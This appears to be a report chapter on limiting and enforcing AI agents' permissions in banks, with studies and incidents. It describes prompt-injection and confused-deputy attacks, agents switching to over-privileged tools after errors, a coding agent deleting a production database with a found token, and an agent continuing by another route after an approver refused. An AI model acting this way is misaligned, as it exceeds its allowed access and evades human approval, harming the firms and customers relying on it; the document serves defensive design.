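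Banks also have to keep some departments' information from others. An information barrier separates staff who hold confidential information about a company, such as advisers on its planned takeover, from staff who trade its shares or publish research on it. Suppose the report agent can read data on both sides. A trading manager asks why loans to retailers have become riskier, and the agent explains that a named retailer is in talks to restructure its debt. The manager now has information the barrier should have kept from them, even though the agent changed no records. To prevent this, the bank can run a separate report agent on each side, each with its own read permissions.

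An agent that has read a customer's details can also leak them through a later write, such as an email, a support ticket, a web search or the arguments of a call to an outside service. An attacker might cause this with a prompt injection. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe 11 real attacks on agentic systems, including the theft of data through Microsoft Copilot. They say the Copilot attack violated security principles including least privilege.

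It therefore makes sense to assess read and write permissions together. For each agent, the bank can compare the most sensitive data it can read with the widest audience its writes can reach. The onboarding agent reads passports, but only onboarding staff see its staging records. If the bank gave it an email tool, the same read permission would become much more dangerous.

### How two acceptable agents can create a prohibited path

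This comparison fails if one agent does the reading and another does the writing. Suppose the bank later gives two agents in the table one more permission each. When the onboarding agent fails to read a document, it may now save the document to a shared folder for engineers to investigate. The coding agent may now read that folder to reproduce the faults.

Both additions have a good reason, and each looks acceptable on its own. The onboarding agent still cannot touch the code, and the coding agent still cannot open the document store. However, outside contractors can read the coding agent's branches. The path then runs as follows:

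1. The onboarding agent fails to read a customer's passport and saves a copy to the shared folder.
2. The coding agent opens the copy and reproduces the fault.
3. It adds the passport to its branch as a test file.
4. A contractor opens the branch and sees the passport.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such paths from the permissions alone. Least privilege concerns what one agent can access, whereas "least autonomy" also covers the access of every agent it can influence. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write somewhere the other can read. Two agents that can message each other directly may influence each other, because a reply can carry instructions back.

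Parisel scores each such link by how far apart the two agents' resources are in the organisation, because not every link is worth investigating. The distance between two different resources is F × 2^−(2D + 1). D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F rises from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the data. The score for a link through a shared resource is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read.

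In the passport example, the onboarding agent writes customer records, which belong to customer operations, and the coding agent reads code, which belongs to technology. Only the bank as a whole contains both, so D is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. With Parisel's multiplier of 1.75 for highly confidential data, the score is 0.875. In the worked example, Parisel keeps links that score at least 0.21875, so this link would be kept too.

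The analysis then combines the permissions of all agents connected by a chain of links. If policy requires the bank to keep customer documents separate from code that outsiders can see, the combined permissions break the rule and the analysis flags the pair. A flag means that someone should review the path, not that a passport has ever moved along it. The simplest fix would be to remove the coding agent's access to the folder and give it artificial documents with the same faults.

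The method also checks for cases where an agent can influence the decision on its own access request because it can write the evidence that the approving agent reads. A bank that used agents as maker and checker would want to know about such a link.

However, the analysis checks for forbidden combinations only along links that score above the threshold, so it could miss the paths that a bank cares about most. Two teams in the same department would have a D of 2 and could score at most 0.0625, so with Parisel's example threshold the analysis would ignore a folder they share. If an information barrier ran between those teams, the bank would need a lower threshold or a separate check on every folder that crosses the barrier.

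The results also depend on people describing the bank's resources and rules correctly. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company and leaves testing its accuracy in practice to future research. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access. For now, a bank can at least list every place that one agent writes to and another reads from, and name someone responsible for each.

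### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

If a bank gives an agent both a narrow tool and a broad one, the model has to choose between them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this choice. They built 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as business, databases and coding. Each scenario contained a request and six tools, three of which had more privilege than the task needed.

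Any one of the six tools could complete the task, so an agent never needed a privileged one. Two language models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded unclear cases. To see how agents responded to setbacks, the researchers made each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error the first time the agent called it, though a second call would succeed. The privileged tools always worked immediately.

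An agent had up to five turns. Its behaviour counted as over-privileged if it used a privileged tool while at least one ordinary tool remained untried. In one scenario, an agent had to enrol a student on a course. The enrolment service returned a temporary error with an instruction to retry, but the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

The 11 models varied widely in how often they used a privileged tool unnecessarily. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 64.9% of scenarios, and LLaMA-3.1-8B did so in 55.9%. Six models exceeded 30%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In business tasks, which include finance, the rates ranged from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B.

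Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a privileged tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A bank that tested the model only when every system was working could therefore miss most of this behaviour.

The researchers also tried three ways to reduce it:

- **General safety training** did not reliably help. Training one model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In another model, the rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.
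- **Prompt instructions** told the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. They lowered the rates of three Qwen3 models, but the effect weakened after ordinary tools had failed.
- **Training on privilege choices** worked better. The researchers first showed models examples of good choices and then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

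These figures do not estimate how often agents overreach in normal work, because the tools were simulated and the ordinary ones always failed at first, which should not happen in working bank systems. The models are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026. But even after special training, Qwen3-8B chose a privileged tool unnecessarily in more than a quarter of scenarios. A bank that removes the privileged tool does not have to rely on the model's choice. IMDA likewise prefers access controls that make a tool impossible to call over prompts that tell the agent not to call it.

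### A coding agent that deleted production data

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments, shows what can happen when an agent can reach a broad permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

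PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud provider. The agent found a long-lived Railway access token in a file. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to manage its web domains. But the token also allowed its holder to delete stored data in both staging and production. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single request, which removed the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

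The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents. Railway later recovered the database, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on the provider's blog that PocketOS got all its data back.

A token with permission only to manage domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. A token that worked only in the staging environment would also have protected the production data. As a second defence, PocketOS could have kept the agent from reading the file that contained the token. This would have been useful but weaker, since the agent might have found another copy. The permission table above denies the coding agent both production data and credentials for this reason.

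The incident also shows why a bank should label the tool and not just the action. If someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company had 48 hours to reverse it. The same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. On the effect scale, the website deletion was a reversible write and the programming interface deletion was irreversible. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay would not have stopped the agent, but it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion itself.

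Railway's interface treated the agent like any other program with a valid token, so a faulty script could have caused the same loss. But an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it, so a credential that sat harmlessly on a disk for months can become dangerous when a bank introduces an agent.

PocketOS was lucky to recover all its data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data.

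### Whether narrow permissions prevent useful work

Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful, because part of its value is that it can find its own way through a task. If overdue loans rose because another department reclassified them, for example, the report agent could report the rise, but explaining it may require access to data that nobody expected the agent to need.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this makes least privilege harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance. An agent's purpose depends on the user's request, which may be vague and may change. In their example, an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a platform for managing code, needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer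 needs to write in GitLab, but it may need to read a second issue that the first depends on.

Software could try to predict the right permissions from each new request, but text from outsiders that the agent may already have read could influence the prediction. Clearing the agent's memory before each prediction would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned so far.

The usual approach is to grant an agent access for each task instead of giving it permanent permissions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the agent write a plan before it reads any outside data and name the tool each step needs. The software then provides only that tool during that step. If the plan is to calculate a total and email the result, the agent cannot send email while it is calculating. The agent's role also limits its permissions,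 so a bad plan cannot give a read-only agent permission to write.

A bank can set an agent's access for each task instead of permanently. For example, an agent that prepares a quarterly summary gets read access to the database, and gets write access only when somebody assigns it a task to update records.

A fixed plan may be wrong, or an unexpected result may make it useless, and the agent then has to plan again after it has read outside data. Although a hidden instruction in that data cannot add a step to a fixed plan, a false figure can still pass from one step to the next.

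Developers can also undo the protection by accident. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, a task's tool list overrides the agent's general list. If the developer does not write a list for the task, the agent can use every tool on its general list. A bank would be safer if a task without a list got no tools.

Del Rosario and colleagues provide designs and working code, but they do not measure how much useful work the restrictions prevent. The restrictions probably prevent little useful work by the report, policy-check and onboarding agents, because their tasks repeat. Staff can write permissions once for each type of task, so nobody has to predict them from each request.

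The coding agent is harder to restrict, since the cause of a fault may lie almost anywhere in the code. One compromise is to let it read most of the code but write to only a small part of it, with no access to customer data or credentials. When it needs more, it can ask a person for extra access that expires at the end of the task. The bank has to answer these requests quickly, because engineers who wait days for an answer will press for broad, permanent access instead.

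## Enforcing permissions when the agent runs

A permission table has no effect until software applies it to each tool call. The software has to establish which agent is making the call and on whose behalf, then decide whether to allow the call.

### One tool call from request to execution

Suppose an onboarding officer assigns application 1042 to the onboarding agent. The agent reads the form, and its model outputs a tool call to enter the company's address in the staging record. The call then goes through five steps:

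1. The software that runs the agent presents a credential, which proves that the call comes from the onboarding agent and belongs to this task.
2. A policy service looks up the delegated authority. The officer may edit application 1042 and has passed on only the right to stage extracted details.
3. The policy service compares the tool and its arguments with the bank's rules, and allows the call, refuses it or escalates it to a person.
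4. If the answer is yes, a credential service issues a token, a string that another system accepts as proof of permission. This one works only for application 1042 in the staging database, and expires after two minutes.
5. The software attaches the token and runs the function. The database checks the token and saves the address, and the software returns the result to the model.

Step 1 is authentication, which establishes who is asking. Steps 2 and 3 are authorisation, which decides whether the request is allowed. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

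This design never gives the model the token, so no hidden instruction can make the model reveal or reuse it. Companies often instead give an agent a fixed set of credentials for every tool its role might need, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*.

Step 3 is easy to leave out by accident. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that they control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorise each call. A bank that uses such a framework has to add the check itself. The check should fail closed, meaning the software refuses calls when the policy service is down.

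### Why the check must sit outside the model

An instruction in the agent's prompt to "only edit application 1042" would be simpler, and the model would usually follow it, but a prompt injection in the applicant's documents could override it.

The instruction may also disappear during a long task, because the software often condenses the earlier conversation to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which condensing kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. It also cites a study of instruction files, where developers write standing rules for an agent. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the surrounding software.

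A policy check in software outside the model returns the same result for the same tool call under the same rules, whatever led the model to make the call. The rules may still be wrong, but staff can read, test and correct them.

The agent must also be unable to change the check. This matters most for the coding agent, which could loosen its own limits if it had write access to the repository where the bank kept the policy files. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a store the agent cannot modify.

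### Whose identity the agent uses

Banks can choose among three arrangements for step 1:

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name the database logs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Whatever the bank grants this agent | The agent's | The agent may have more access than the person asking |
| Acting on behalf of a user | Some or all of the user's access | Both names, if the system supports it | The user may have far more access than the task needs |
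| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account's | Nobody can tell the programs apart, or stop one without stopping all |

The shared account is the weakest choice, although it is often the quickest to set up because it already exists. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents*, an identity vendor's guide, recommends a separate identity for each agent, as OSFI does.

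An agent's own account suits the policy-check agent, which might process a batch overnight with no user present. It is riskier for the report agent, which answers requests from people with different access rights. If an analyst who may see only retail loans asks it to compare retail arrears with corporate ones, the database returns the corporate figures because the agent is authorised to read them.

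Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The remedy is to allow a call only if the agent's, the user's and the task's permissions all cover it. The report agent would then refuse the analyst's request but could answer the same question from the chief risk officer, if the task also required corporate data.

The problem gets worse when agents can send each other messages. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a web search agent from an untrusted supplier and a trusted agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the trusted agent opened the front door when the search agent asked it to. A bank system that receives a request passed along by agents should therefore check the authority of whoever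 started the chain, as well as that of the last agent in it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any code or tool output, so text the agent reads later cannot raise the limit. Each sub-agent can receive only permissions within that limit.

Outsiders can also hijack an internal AI tool. Attackers did this at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, as one step in a theft that took months to prepare, according to a Futurism report on the exchange's own investigation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, a bank's existing defences against fraud and intrusion matter as much as before, but the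 bank now also has to protect its agents as privileged accounts.

### What OAuth, MCP and NIST's work provide

Banks can use OAuth for the credentials in step 4. It is a common standard that lets a program access a service without the user's password. Someone approves a set of scopes, such as "read email", and the program receives a token limited to them. Tokens can expire, the issuer can revoke them, and an extension called token exchange can record both the user and the agent acting for them.

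OAuth does not check whether a particular call fits the task, and its scopes are often broad. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) note in *MiniScope* that permission to send messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, typically covers every user in the workspace. They also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions that covered 50 functions when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones included changing and deleting emails.

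The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. It defines how software lists available tools, calls them and returns results. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth and require a server to accept only tokens issued for it and not to pass a client's token on to another service. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) quotes the 2026 specification, which recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when the agent needs them.

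Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the protocol has no way to express rules such as "only the application assigned to this task". A server can label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and client software should not rely on it unless the server is trusted. A bank can therefore learn how the tools connect from a vendor's claim to support MCP, but very little about who may use them.

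The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the gap. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and took comments until April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, could apply to agents in companies. It sets no requirements, so for now a bank can use it mainly as a list of questions for suppliers.

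### A policy rule for the onboarding agent

The rule below covers the tool that writes to the staging record. The software reads it from the top and stops at the first line that applies.

```
Tool: stage_detail

REFUSE    if the application is not the one assigned to this task
REFUSE    if the officer who assigned the task may not edit the application
ESCALATE  if the field is "address" and the value differs from the company register
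ALLOW     if the field is company name, registration number, address or directors
REFUSE    everything else
```

Suppose the model makes a call to stage "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" as the address for application 1042. This is the assigned application, the officer may edit it, and the register shows the same address. The first three lines do not apply, so the fourth allows the call.

Suppose the model swaps two digits and submits a call to stage the same address for application 1024. The first line applies, so the software blocks the call and returns the reason, and the model can correct the number and try again. The software would also block the call if a hidden instruction had caused it, because the rule depends only on the call and the bank's own records.

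If a developer later adds a field for the customer's risk rating, the last line stops the agent from writing to it until someone changes the rule. But the rule checks only the address against an outside source, so an incorrect name for a director would get through.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

Researchers have built several systems that automate or extend rules like this one. Most test them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. Testers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

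Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses rules much like the one above. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions, forbidding rules take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. The new part is that a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

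A program called a solver then checks each policy update. The software applies the update automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one blocked. Any other update needs someone's approval. For example, the software could automatically narrow the onboarding agent's policy from "any of this officer's applications" to "application 1042", but it would need approval to add an email tool. Even if a hidden instruction causes the model that writes the policies to propose a broader one, that policy cannot take effect without approval.

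With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of updates were expansions that needed a decision.

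The 1.0% figure excludes two tasks in which the attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop this attack because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel. A misleading company document that makes the onboarding agent stage the wrong director would be a similar case. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

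### Permissions scoped to one task

MiniScope finds the least powerful set of OAuth scopes that covers every step of an agent's plan for a task. It does this by ranking scopes by how many functions each one unlocks, then solving an optimisation problem. If the user has not yet granted the scopes it selects, MiniScope prompts the user to grant them.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It added 1–6% to the running time. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, the choices were often too broad, particularly for services with many overlapping scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

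MiniScope's evaluation did not measure attack success, and the method does not try to stop misuse within a scope that the user has granted. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds that MiniScope does not discuss this possibility. MiniScope gives the user final authority over permissions, which would be a problem in a bank, where an analyst should not be able to approve access to payroll data. The method looks more useful for checking whether a vendor's connector requests more permissions than it needs.

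ToolFence, by Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), also controls where each argument's value can come from. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the supplier named in a particular bill. An attacker who plants a different account number in another document could redirect the payment using the same tool the agent already needs for the task. ToolFence requires the recipient to come from the user's request or the source the user named. It also limits how often the agent may use each permission and at which stage of the task. If the original permissions omit a legitimate step, a separate model can review the request and add it.

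On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, attack success fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The average task took 1.63 times as long. Checking where values came from accounted for much of the protection. In a test on ASB with another model, attack success was 5.1% with the full system and 24.0% without those checks.

ToolFence did much worse against attacks that unfold over many steps, in which each planted record looks like a normal part of the work. These attacks still succeeded in 20% to 38% of attempts, depending on the model. ToolFence also let through some false payments in a task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Checking where a value came from can't reveal that the user was deceived into supplying it. The onboarding agent has the same weakness, because a forged company document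 can come from the source the bank told the agent to use.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data by how far the bank can trust it and who may read it. The labels stay with the data as the agent works. Once the model has read untrusted text, FIDES blocks it from making consequential tool calls.

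On its own, that rule would stop the onboarding agent as soon as it opened an applicant's form. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores the form in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address into another variable. The main model then passes that variable to the staging tool without reading it. A hidden line in the form could still produce a false address, but it could not make the agent call a different tool.

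On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, and none succeeded with FIDES and its policies switched on. However, GPT-4o completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks with this protection, compared with 98.8% without it. Many of the failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed more tasks.

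Ji and colleagues built SEAgent after their smart-lock demonstration. It labels tools, agents and databases rather than individual pieces of data. During a task, it graphs how information moves and blocks forbidden paths, such as one from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool. Because it follows messages between agents, it can catch a confused deputy that a check on single calls would miss.

SEAgent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero, and its policy checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds. Ji and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks with a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on some tasks and worse on others. They tested the defence against confused deputies only on their own example because they lacked a large benchmark. SEAgent allows any action that no policy forbids, so a gap in its policies can let an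 attack through, whereas Progent blocks any call that its rules don't cover.

One of SEAgent's standard policies blocks moderately or highly sensitive writes that follow from unverified outside data. This would interfere with the onboarding agent, because every application is unverified outside data. The bank could label the staging tool as low sensitivity, which would be reasonable as long as nothing leaves the staging record without approval. If someone later connected that record directly to the customer database, the label would be wrong and SEAgent could not detect the error.

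### What the tests leave out

| System | Test | Attack success | Task completion | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| MiniScope | Artificial requests, ten services | Not measured | Not measured | 1–6% more time; users confirm 18–60% of requests |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% to 0% | 66.3% to 64.3% | 1.63 times as long |
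| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successes to none | Banking tasks: 98.8% to 52.5% | Extra calls to a second model |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks | 39.14% to 0% | One tool: 70.3% to 74.7%; two: 79.3% to 71.3%; three or more: 63.4% to 67.9% | 3–6 ms per policy check |

The systems cannot be ranked from these figures because the researchers used different models and mixes of attacks. This is partly why 21% of attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded in one study and 39% in another.

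The tests also favour the defences in ways a bank could not reproduce. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Bank staff would have to label fields without knowing where an attack will come from. AgentDojo's banking tasks are also closer to one customer's payments and account settings than to a bank's internal work. The benchmark measures deliberate attacks, so a zero in the table does not show whether a defence would prevent honest mistakes, such as the swapped digits in application 1042.

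The report, policy-check and onboarding agents repeat the same kinds of tasks, so a bank could get much of the benefit from handwritten rules that allow specific actions and block everything else. ToolFence's results suggest also checking the source of the few arguments that matter most, such as account or registration numbers. Policies that adjust during a task make more sense for the coding agent.

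### Singapore's SAFR white paper

MAS and a group of financial and technology companies have proposed a similar sequence of checks for finance in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), published on 3 July 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, agents increasingly act too fast for people to step in, so SAFR calls for real-time safeguards that keep agents within mandates, policies and risk limits the institution has set in advance.

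SAFR covers what an agent may do and how the institution assesses a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* describes the framework as a set of governance checkpoints. According to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*, SAFR also covers when to involve a person and what to record for each decision. The records should let the institution review an action, establish who was accountable and correct the result if it differed from what the institution intended.

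The use cases are agent-assisted treasury payments, wealth management and client engagement, according to The Edge Singapore's *MAS partners industry to develop safeguards for AI agents in finance*. The treasury case is the closest to internal work. For example, a bank might authorise an agent to prepare payments to approved counterparties up to a daily limit. Before each payment, software would check the recipient and the day's running total against this mandate, and send any payment outside it to the treasury desk. The record would show the mandate, the proposed payment, the result of the check and the name of anyone who approved an exception.

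According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not set supervisory expectations. It also does not signal what MAS will require later. A bank could use SAFR to organise its own controls, but following it would not show that the bank meets the AI risk guidelines MAS issued in October.

### Stopping an agent

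A bank sometimes has to stop an agent mid-task because the agent is behaving oddly or someone may have hijacked it. Closing the chat window or ending the model's loop is not enough, because the agent may have started sub-agents, scheduled a job for later or obtained access tokens that still work.

Stopping an agent completely takes several steps. The policy service rejects all further calls from that agent identity. The credential service stops issuing tokens and revokes those it has issued, including refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new ones. Connected systems end the agent's open sessions. The bank then does the same for every sub-agent, which is possible only if it recorded which agent started which. It also cancels queued jobs and freezes any staged writes that nobody has released.

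Revocation can take longer than it appears to. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the issuer that it is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The two-minute token from application 1042 would work for at most two minutes after being revoked, while a token that lasts a year could work for months.

An agent can also keep its authority after its task ends, even when nothing has gone wrong. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the authority that agents keep after using it, distinguishes permission for each call from least privilege over the whole life of a task. A bank could meet the first requirement and fail the second if the onboarding agent could still open application 1042's documents a week after it finished. The end of a task should therefore trigger the same revocation as an emergency stop.

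If the agent is stopped while a tool is running, the bank may not know whether the action went through. ToolFence treats the permission as used until someone establishes what happened, so a restarted agent cannot repeat a payment that has already gone out. Shah and Kathrotia point out that deleting steps from the agent's conversation does not undo a file change it made or a request it sent.

Deleted steps can still affect the model, because the server that runs it may keep intermediate calculations from earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of this on models from seven open-weight families. In 25 of 63 cases, calculations left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. After a suspected hijack, a bank should start the agent in a new session instead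 of resuming the old one.

The bank should test all this before it needs it. Staff could give a test copy of the onboarding agent a long task with artificial documents, let it start a sub-agent, and then order a stop without warning the team that runs the agent. They would try each old token against every connected system and record when the last one stopped working. If the sub-agent could still read the document store ten minutes later, the test would have found a credential that nobody had listed.

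## Human approval before a write takes effect

When a policy check escalates a tool call or an agent stages a change, a person has to approve or reject it. An agent can do the maker's work, but a bank can't hold an agent accountable, so the bank still has to decide which people count as maker and checker.

### Who may approve an agent's change

The approver should have the authority to make the same change by hand, and should not be the person who launched the task.

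The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an onboarding officer assigns an application to the onboarding agent and then approves the result. The agent is formally the maker and the officer the checker, even though the officer chose the application, wrote the instruction and may have uploaded the documents. A dishonest officer could put a false address in a customer's record this way without involving a colleague. An officer who attached the wrong company's form by mistake could also miss the error, because the agent's output would match what they expected to see. The bank should therefore count whoever launched the task as a maker, along with the agent.

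An agent's developers may also find it hard to judge it objectively. The Financial Stability Board's June draft advised firms to assign monitoring of an AI system to staff who did not design or build it.

Independent checkers may engage less with the work because they had no part in it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on red flags from data tests they had not helped to develop. A bank could let its checkers help write the rules that trigger warnings but keep them out of the individual tasks.

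### What the approver needs to see

Suppose an existing customer applies for a second account, and the onboarding agent proposes a new address. The approval request might look like this:

| Item | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Policy result | Escalated: the new address differs from the company register, which shows 14 Mill Lane, Leeds |
| Old value | 14 Mill Lane, Leeds |
| Proposed value | 41 Mill Lane, Leeds |
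| Source | Utility bill, page 1, uploaded by the applicant (link to the page) |
| Earlier steps | The agent read three documents; the other two give number 14 |
| Agent's explanation | "Updated to match the most recent document" |

Most people would probably approve the change if they saw only the proposed value and the explanation. Comparing the proposed value with the old value and the register suggests that two digits have been swapped, and the approver can use the link to check the bill.

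The agent's explanation comes last in the approval request because a model can write a reassuring explanation for a dangerous action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, recommends showing the software's own warning before the agent's explanation. It also recommends that the software never answer an approval request automatically, and that it withdraw all of an agent's open requests when the agent is stopped, so that nobody can approve one afterwards.

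The earlier steps matter when an action that looks harmless completes a forbidden workflow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

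One study tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
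| The user's restrictions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further benefit of organising that information is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were volunteers recruited through social media, not bank staff. They also had an advantage over a bank's reviewers, because half of what they saw was wrong and errors are harder to spot when they are rare.

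The software should release exactly the change the approver saw, and require new approval if the agent alters any argument. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. So if the checker rejects the new address, the policy service should block that address for the rest of the task, whichever tool the agent tries next.

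### Which writes need approval

A bank can't ask a person about every write, so it needs a rule. One workable rule is to require approval if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Could the write do harm before anyone can undo it?
- Does its value, or the day's total for similar writes, exceed a set limit?
- Does it change or disclose sensitive data, such as identity details or risk ratings?
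- Does it reach outside the bank, or into a system that other teams rely on?

A daily limit on total payments prevents an attacker from getting a large payment through by splitting it into small pieces. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this attack, which succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one.

Here is the rule applied to one write by each example agent, with an invented value limit of $50,000:

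| Write | Harm before undoing? | Over the limit? | Sensitive? | Wide reach? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent saves a figure in a draft | No | No | No | No | No approval |
| Policy-check agent passes a $250,000 payment | Yes, once the money leaves | Yes | No | Yes | A compliance officer approves |
| Coding agent's change enters the main code | Yes, if it runs before anyone notices | No | No | Yes | An engineer who did not request it approves |
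| Onboarding agent's new address enters the live record | Yes, if the bank posts a letter | No | Yes | Yes | An officer who did not launch the task approves |

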